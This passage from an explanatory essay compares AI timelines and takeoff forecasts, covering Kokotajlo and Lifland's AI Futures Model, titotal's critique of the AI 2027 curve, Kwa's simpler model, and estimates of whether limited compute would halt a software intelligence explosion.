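times as long as the one before. This is the formula from the ten-doublings example with m/β in place of r. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the accelerating case a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last and taste alone does not produce an explosion. In practice the company also keeps buying chips, which makes takeoff faster than this ratio suggests. Across the simulations, some runs go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion fizzles out until more computing power arrives.

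### Two forecasters in one model

The two forecasters' medians around the start of 2026 were:

| Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, model output | late 2029 | late 2030 |
| Automated Coder, own forecast | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| TED-AI, own forecast | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo built the model together, but Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder was about two and a half years later than Kokotajlo's. Replacing Lifland's parameters with Kokotajlo's would move the model's output from late 2030 to late 2029, closing about one year of the gap. The remaining year and a half comes from an adjustment Lifland makes to the output by judgement. Parameters therefore explain less than half of the difference at this milestone.

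Their inputs differ most clearly in the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's requirement had been three years at an 80% success rate, while Lifland's was about 130 years. Both had the horizon doubling every 5.5 months. At that steady pace, growing from 3 years to 130 takes between five and six doublings, or about two and a half years. The forecasts from their runs were only about a year apart, presumably because superexponential growth makes the last doublings quick, though their other inputs differ too.

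The shape of the horizon curve matters at least as much. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential and kept his other parameters fixed, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which fitted recent data better, the forecast was 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an even wider range for the Automated Coder, from 2028 to 2049, depending on the parameter that makes each doubling easier or harder than the last.

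Kokotajlo doubted that his other parameters should stay fixed in this test. Under the natural reading of "time horizon", an AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Someone who insists on exponential growth must therefore mean something else by "horizon", and may need a different requirement for the Automated Coder, because changing one setting can change what the other measures.

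The important input for takeoff is the taste slope, which is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 3 and Lifland's was 2.3. Both put a top researcher's taste at about four times the median researcher's. With everything else at Lifland's December medians, the formula above makes each doubling take about 1.07 times as long as the last with Lifland's slope and 0.89 times as long with Kokotajlo's. This is a pure parameter disagreement of modest size, but the two values fall on either side of the break-even slope of about 2.5, so the process slows with Lifland's value and accelerates with Kokotajlo's.

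### Adjustments outside the model

Lifland adjusts the model's two main results in opposite directions. He puts the Automated Coder later than the model's result because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes, and because it assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. His experience with one of the *AI 2027* models supports the first reason. That model gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland adjusted his own forecast to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

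Lifland then adjusts his forecast towards a faster takeoff. With his parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the general economy. These take longer to get going than software research, but a year or more might be enough for them to matter. He also thinks that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments, whereas the model keeps the need for computing power constant.

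These adjustments show that Lifland doubts the model's structure, because the 43% already averages over his uncertainty about every parameter. If he thought the model contained all the important causes, he would have no reason to adjust that figure.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder is about a year and a half later than the model's output, while his median for TED-AI is about a year and a half earlier. The interval between his two medians is therefore about two and a half years, compared with about five and a half in the model's output.

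Kokotajlo kept the model's median date for coding but widened the distribution. He gave a 9% chance of a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He intuitively expected earlier dates than the model's but mostly deferred to it. He trusted the model less on takeoff and, like Lifland, moved some probability from slow outcomes to fast ones.

Kokotajlo also questioned one of the model's general results, that early automation of coding goes with a fast takeoff. The argument for this correlation is that if AI can automate coding within a year, that milestone required little additional computing power and algorithmic progress, so the later milestones probably require little too. He saw a case for the opposite. If coding takes decades to automate, enormous numbers of chips will have accumulated by then, and the first AI to automate it could use them to improve very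 quickly. Changing the values of the existing parameters would not settle which account is right.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about parameter values. He wanted to think more about steps that must happen one after another, since the model assumes that computing power for experiments is the main bottleneck. Lifland's adjustments support this view, because accounting for a few factors missing from the model moved his three-year probability by 17 percentage points. But the taste slope is a counterexample, since measuring it better could show whether taste alone is enough for acceleration. Kokotajlo also expected little empirical evidence on takeoff within a year, but by August 2026 an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research had led Lifland to raise his slope from 2.1 to 2.3.

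### The curve behind AI 2027

The older timelines forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. This milestone was somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. The AI had to match a company with 30 copies of each coder, every copy as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast. The simpler of the forecast's two versions extended the time-horizon trend, starting from 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic six weeks. This version then shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

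The most disputed part was the shape of the trend. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalls assigning a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this forecast. The objection to the curve follows from adding up the doublings. After n of them, the time elapsed is

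4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) months.

As n grows without limit, this approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. One reader tested this by starting the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. titotal argued that the curve needed strong evidence because its forecast depended so little on AI's current ability.

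According to titotal, the predecessor model had almost no support. It assumed that each doubling of the AI time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. The 10% was fixed, so the simulations contained no uncertainty about one of their most influential inputs. The historical record had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model's adjustment for AI speeding up research also conflicted with the forecasters' own beliefs. Applied to past years, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had put the effect of AI assistance at 3 to 30%.

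The second version, which the forecasters preferred, started from scores on a set of AI research tasks and then added estimates for the remaining gaps. titotal found that the simulation did not use the curve fitted to those scores. The forecasters had entered the date by judgement instead.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path, and they withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also accepted that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary. But they defended modelling influences that nobody can yet measure, arguing that leaving out an important cause is also an assumption. They added that someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that the trend was not inherently superexponential should still give more than a 10% chance to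 superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, but later revised this to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

The dispute involves disagreement about both parameters and model structure. The 10% is a parameter, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary exponential, so someone who doubts only that growth is superexponential can express that doubt within the model. No value of the parameter produces titotal's alternative curve, which belongs to a different family. The critique seems right on this point, because the data could not distinguish between the families, the choice of family could completely change the answer, and the published spread of dates did not account for that choice.

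Lifland has since become more confident that growth is superexponential. In the new model he gives this a probability of about 90%, this time with a wide range for its strength. His main argument is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. He also thinks that an AI able to do 100-year tasks needs few extra skills to do 500-year ones, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. titotal had questioned both arguments, pointing out that long tasks offer far less training data than short ones. Lifland says the shape of the growth curve is very hard to set. His forecast still moved later because other changes to the model outweighed this one.

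### From January 2027 to December 2031

With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the simpler *AI 2027* model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. With exponential growth it gave September 2028. The new model, again with his median parameters, gives December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues break down the five-year move from the superexponential case, which is the closer match to the new model:

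| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year | parameter |
| Less effect from AI research automation before the milestone | about 2 years | mixed |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | about 1 year | parameter in this model |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year | structural |

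The clearest structural change in the AI Futures Model is that it adds experiment compute as an input to software progress. Its predecessor treated research labour as the only input, so no choice of parameter values could have made compute a bottleneck.

The two years from research automation have two sources, and the published breakdown does not divide the time between them. One is that the old model lacked diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled research effort, the growth rate of software efficiency also permanently doubled. In the new model, a one-off doubling of effort speeds up growth for a while, but S then rises faster, each further improvement becomes harder, and growth falls back towards its previous rate. This is a structural correction. The old model could be described as roughly the new one with β set to zero, but the forecasters had not chosen that value or realised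 that they were assuming it.

The other source is the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The older model assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the finished system made research 16 times as fast, the halfway system would make it four times as fast. The new model calculates the intermediate gains from the share of tasks automated, and they are much smaller. About half of this difference came from a bug in the old code and the rest from the choice of interpolation. The bug was neither a parameter disagreement nor a structural one, since it didn't reflect anyone's belief. The interpolation rule is part of the model's structure, but it stands in for a series of guessed numbers, and a forecaster could have reached the same result by guessing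 lower ones.

The slower inputs are also hard to classify as a matter of parameters or model structure. Here the forecasters supply numbers for the future growth of computing power and staff, so revising that growth is a parameter change. In GATE, the same revision would require a different account of how investors behave.

Model structure therefore explains between one and three of the five years. Only about 0.6 years came from new data showing that time horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters predicted. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

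The effect of the new structure also depends on its parameters. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said that his date had moved from about 2027 to about 2029, less than half as far as Lifland's. The five-year shift therefore applies to the two models at Lifland's settings, and someone using other settings would get a different estimate of how much structure matters.

### Takeoff in the two models

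The older takeoff model listed milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened that time to account for the speed-up they expected from AI at that point. Their estimate for the first step implied a value for r, given as 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. Each doubling of research speed therefore took about 0.7 times as long as the last (0.64 with the first value, 0.78 with the second).

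The new model's median ratio is about 1.2. In the ten-doublings example, where the first doubling takes six months, a ratio of 0.7 gives a total of 1.6 years and a ratio of 1.2 gives 13 years. The two models' actual forecasts differ much less than this because the new model includes growth in the company's computing power, which the old one held constant. The new model still gives a 38% probability to a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

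The parameter changed from 0.7 to 1.2 because the new model derives it differently. The new model calculates this ratio from three estimates: how much better the top researchers are than the median researcher at choosing experiments, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute most of the change to the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. They based it on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human performance on other tasks, whereas in the old model it was only implicit in a guess about a future milestone. The assumption can now at least be checked against evidence, although progress on other tasks may be a poor guide to research taste.

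The range of uncertainty also includes the old result. With Lifland's parameters, the ratio is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a ratio below the old model's median. Someone who still expects the *AI 2027* timetable could therefore accept the new model's structure.

### A smaller model of the same process

Thomas Kwa of METR tested how much the dates depend on the model's details by building a simpler one. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and his has eight. In Kwa's model software efficiency grows at a rate of

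(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β),

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI cannot do. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but it never reaches 100%.

Kwa removed time horizons because he thought them too poorly defined to show whether growth is superexponential. He also left out research taste and full automation, and ruled out superexponential growth unless inputs also grow superexponentially. Most of his choices delay automation, but letting enough computing power make up for any shortage of labour brings it forward. At current rates of growth in chips and algorithms, his median date for automating 99% of AI research is still the middle of 2032.

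Two very different model structures thus put roughly similar milestones in the early 2030s. This is some evidence that the timing of research automation does not depend on the disputed curve, but it is weaker than it looks because Kwa took many of his parameter ranges from existing forecasting models and conversations, and spent about 15 hours on the work. His model is most sensitive to β and to the rate at which gains in effective compute turn into automated tasks. It puts 99% automation after 2036 only if both values are pessimistic.

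This reassurance from the simpler model does not apply to takeoff. Kwa presents the model only as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, because superhuman research taste could make later progress faster than his equations allow. He removed the part of the AI Futures Model that mostly determines its takeoff speed.

### Revisions in 2026

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. Some mistakenly compared the most likely year from *AI 2027* with the new model's result at median parameters, and attributed to Kokotajlo a default setting that was Lifland's. Lifland and colleagues responded with a dated history of both forecasters' medians for AGI, by which they now mean TED-AI. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By January 2024 they were 2027 and 2038, and by April 2025 they were 2028 and 2031. Most of the convergence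 came before the two shared a detailed model, and afterwards the gap widened slightly, to about four years.

The April 2026 revision changed the model's parameters but not its structure. After METR published an improved version of its time-horizon measurements and new AI systems continued the fast recent trend, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Lifland's previous median as early 2032, slightly earlier than the December figure. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

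In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the model's structure by adding two alternatives to time horizons for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive: the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift gets the most weight. The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than its time horizon, and the result depends less on whether growth is superexponential, so the curve that titotal criticised matters less.

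A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates for its three inputs are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. His estimates draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate their gains. A constant bias would distort the estimated doubling time less than the estimated level of uplift, though the early survey also covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool.

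The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, since all three depend on the forecasters' judgement about what an Automated Coder requires. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

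The August revision also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This is a version of Ord's generation time, and it makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought that other unmodelled steps might slow takeoff too, so he imposed a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations. He also gave most simulations a maximum length of two, five or ten years to represent automated chip production. With these limits, he expressed doubts about the model's structure as rough parameters. Under his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

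The medians have moved as follows:

| Forecast | Coding milestone, Kokotajlo | Coding milestone, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | early 2029 or sooner | slightly earlier |

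The coding milestone is the superhuman coder in the first row and the Automated Coder in the others. The August forecasts were the latest the AI Futures Project had published by late November 2026. They assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown by governments. Earlier forecasts did not make clear whether they assumed this.

Changes to the model delayed Lifland's coding date by several years in 2025. In 2026, new parameter values brought it forward by almost two years, while the August changes to the model's structure hardly moved it. Structural changes still mattered for takeoff, because accounting for retraining time slowed the takeoff the model predicted, and both forecasters continued to use their own judgement to adjust that prediction towards a faster takeoff.

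A reader pointed out in the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, yet more data had not brought his and Lifland's forecasts any closer. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The reader also asked which milestones would resolve the difference, but the replies did not name any.

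## Whether limited computing power would stop a software intelligence explosion

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's model, research needs both good ideas and computing power for experiments. Some forecasters doubt that computing power would limit research for long, and expect a company with millions of AI researchers to keep speeding up its research on the chips it already owns. Sceptics reply that finding out what works in machine learning requires experiments, which need chips, so beyond some point extra researchers would add very little. The two sides disagree about what causes progress, but Whitfill and Wu's equation can express both views, so much of the argument since 2025 has been about the value of a single number.

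### One formula for both views

Davidson's 2023 model and GATE use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to combine work on different tasks. In this dispute it combines research labour L with computing power for experiments K:

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is the effective research input and a is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1 − a).

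Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while the stock of chips stays the same. The table shows the resulting research output. Its last column applies each value of σ to Ada's ten doublings, assuming that r (the returns to research effort) is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months.

| σ | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling | Ada's ten doublings |
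|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 122 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 | 61 years |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 | 25 years |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none | 17 years |
| 1.5 | 166 | 129,000 | none | 8 years |
| Only labour matters | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none | 3.1 years |

At σ = 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers only doubles output, and having a million times as many raises it no further. At σ = 1.5, Ada's doublings take longer and longer until about the seventh, then start to speed up, because by then labour has largely replaced compute.

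Whitfill and Wu put F into the usual equation for software progress, in which efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to F^λ × A^(−β) and r = λ/β. They then worked out when growth becomes explosive once AI can replace human researchers and the hardware stays fixed:

- if σ is above 1, when r is above 1;
- if σ equals 1, when (1 − a) × r is above 1;
- if σ is below 1, only when β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

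If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In the long run, then, r hardly matters unless σ is at least 1. Over a shorter period, the size of the maximum speedup matters more than whether there is a maximum. At σ = 0.9, research could still become hundreds of times faster before limited compute stopped further acceleration.

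The ceiling also depends on the weight a, which equals compute's share of research spending if companies divide their budgets efficiently. At σ = 0.7 the ceiling is 5 if compute and labour have equal weights, 2.6 if compute has two thirds of the weight, and 13 if it has one third. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, which favours the sceptics. But if companies have bought chips faster than they could hire good researchers, labour may be the scarcer input today, and extra AI researchers would be worth more than we would estimate from spending shares.

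### Estimates of r

The research organisation Forethought has argued at greatest length that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied on historical studies, mostly from Epoch AI, that compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research input. They assumed that σ was 1, so limited computing power put no hard ceiling on progress. Davidson said soon afterwards that this value was probably a little too high.

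Davidson's simulations with Tom Houlden later in 2025 used a median r of 1.2, the same as Ada's. Davidson spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58% chance that r starts above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A model with fixed hardware can represent a mild shortage of compute by lowering r. For example, with equal weights and σ = 1, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6. But no constant r can represent a hard ceiling, because the effective returns keep shrinking as labour grows.

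Company data give lower estimates. Besides counting papers, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, these rates give an r of about 0.96. This method omits outside research that OpenAI drew on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

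*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses round figures in which efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. It also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in staff and compute, r would be 2.1. The definition of software progress can therefore change r about twofold, while Davidson allowed a threefold margin on either side of the median.

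### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's writers quantified the sceptics' case in 2025. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In a reply for Forethought, Davidson was unsure where the tenfold limit came from but reconstructed the reasoning. With σ at 0.7, the formula caps research at about six times today's speed, and progress slows near that cap as ideas get harder to find. Davidson understood economists' estimates for other industries to run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

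Davidson's best objection is that the studies typically observe a ratio of labour to capital that varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. In the formula above, doubling labour raises output by 33% at σ = 0.5, by 41% at σ = 1 and by 44% at σ = 1.5. Data from that range can barely distinguish these values, yet a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output 2-fold at σ = 0.5 and 166-fold at σ = 1.5. The objection weakens the sceptics' evidence but does not show that σ is any higher in AI research.

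Other replies do support a higher value. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, though they might need experiments to find out which arrangement worked. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that research would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. AI can also improve in several ways, including better use of existing models and better training data, so an explosion may need only one that avoids the bottleneck.

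Davidson puts σ between 0.83 and 1, largely for another reason, which is that lower values imply a maximum speed-up too low to believe. Davidson asked AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. On this basis, Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The range for σ therefore depends on a judgement about the maximum speed-up, which σ is meant to determine, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low cap.

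Davidson adds that the choice within this range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the formula already gives 32 times the output at the top of the range and only 10 times at the bottom for a thousandfold increase in labour. Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware, and was unsure whether this differed from Epoch AI's view.

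### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the CES formula implies that

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute).

Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the past decade, so it should be possible to estimate σ from how companies changed their compute per employee. The sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database, and compute prices come from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from financial statements and estimated the rest from job advertisements and salary websites.

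The regression has two forms. In the first, research needs raw computing power. In the second, it needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so K becomes research compute divided by training compute.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
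| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The standard errors of the two main estimates are 0.34 and 0.18, and they roughly double when Whitfill and Wu simulate errors in the data. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion is therefore possible under the first form of the regression but not under the second, although both use data from the same companies and years.

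Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is true of the second column but not entirely of the first. In the first column, changing how compute prices are calculated lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements, though the estimate's margin of error includes 1.

### How the structural choice comes back

The two columns differ because one treats the price of compute as having fallen and the other treats it as having risen. Over the decade, companies moved spending from wages towards chips. Each arithmetic operation became much cheaper over that period, and by that measure companies were substituting compute for their other inputs. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If that is the relevant price, companies spent a larger share on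 compute even as it became more expensive, which means they were treating it as a complement. Interpreting the spending data therefore requires first deciding whether research needs near-frontier experiments or just arithmetic operations, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

It is also hard to tell from the data which form is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. This counts against the first form. The second form, which uses the number of near-frontier experiments, depends on how compute is split between research and training. They had only one figure for this, a press report that OpenAI's spending on the two in 2024 was in the ratio 1 to 3. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which makes research compute proportional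 to training compute and the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Research compute therefore drops out of the calculation, and the second estimate shows only that headcount hardly responded to relative prices at a given level of training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two figures may define research differently. If the ratio of experiment compute to training compute stayed constant, getting it wrong would change only the constant in the regression and would not bias σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both estimates.

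Davidson's strongest structural reply in the Forethought note also concerns what the second input is. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If research needs experiments of this kind, both inputs grow together, the ceiling disappears at any value of σ, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If research needs near-frontier experiments, better software does not help, because it makes the experiments and the largest training run more efficient in the same proportion.

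Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that progress does not depend entirely on such experiments, but weaker evidence that they do not matter, since the number of researchers also grew several-fold and may have made up for having fewer experiments.

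*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, summarises work from a University of Chicago laboratory suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related finding that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If that pattern holds, AI researchers restricted to small experiments would miss many of the important gains.

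Other models leave out experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only when AI labour can replace human labour. Its conditions for an explosion are therefore not evidence against the sceptics, whose objection is about compute.

### Experiments and company data from 2026

In October, P-Zero Research, whose unpublished results had led Lifland to change his taste slope in August, released *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a controlled test. It gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, with 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. The model or expert designed the experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them all. At least two of 24 experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt was the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched this baseline with 2.3 times less computing power (95% interval 1.15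 to 4.37).

Better judgement can therefore replace much compute, at least on problems of this size. The problems came with fast, reliable scoring, which most frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, an earlier model's advantage over the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature.

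The test closest to adding labour at fixed compute had one model think for longer between experiments. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain. Estimating σ would require varying both thinking and compute over a wide range, which the study did not do.

*TasteVal* also makes a structural choice that σ does not capture. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as a multiplier on compute, so doubling a researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling the chips. In the CES formula this raises K, and output can grow without limit even if σ is far below 1. The AI Futures Model similarly multiplies taste by the rate of experiments. If Jaffe and Sherburn had instead treated a smarter AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, it would have raised L, and compute would have limited output. Two forecasters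 could therefore agree that σ is 0.5 and still disagree about whether an explosion is possible. If the AI Futures Model uses the rate at which taste improved on *TasteVal* and Kokotajlo's other parameters, the share of simulations in which taste alone produces an explosion rises from 51% to 88%. That result assumes that the recent trend continues and that it carries over to research on thousands of chips.

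Cunningham and colleagues estimate only how strongly a small gain in AI capability raises research output today, so they don't have to choose a full formula for combining labour and compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by about 15%. From reported speed-ups, they roughly estimate the current figure at 9%. A figure above 15% would show that acceleration had begun but not how long it would last, because σ controls how quickly the effect fades as labour outgrows compute.

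Jaffe and Sherburn add better experimental taste to this calculation. If AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers, the threshold is met over most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the threshold is met only in the upper half of that range, and is never met when experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

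Company accounts could in principle be used to estimate how labour and compute substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company could have been substituting AI labour for experiments as that labour became better value, but much of the increase may have replaced work by human programmers. Without figures for total spending on human and AI labour, the increase is weak evidence about the balance between labour and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

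They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI in place of human staff to keep the cost down. A year earlier, Ho and Whitfill had suggested randomising compute budgets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help to set the weight on compute, but to distinguish σ = 0.5 from σ = 1, managers would have to tell a 33% gain from a 41% gain. An experiment that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour on the same chips would distinguish them easily, since the formula predicts about twice the output if σ = 0.5 and ten times if σ = 1.

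## Economists' growth estimates from one formula

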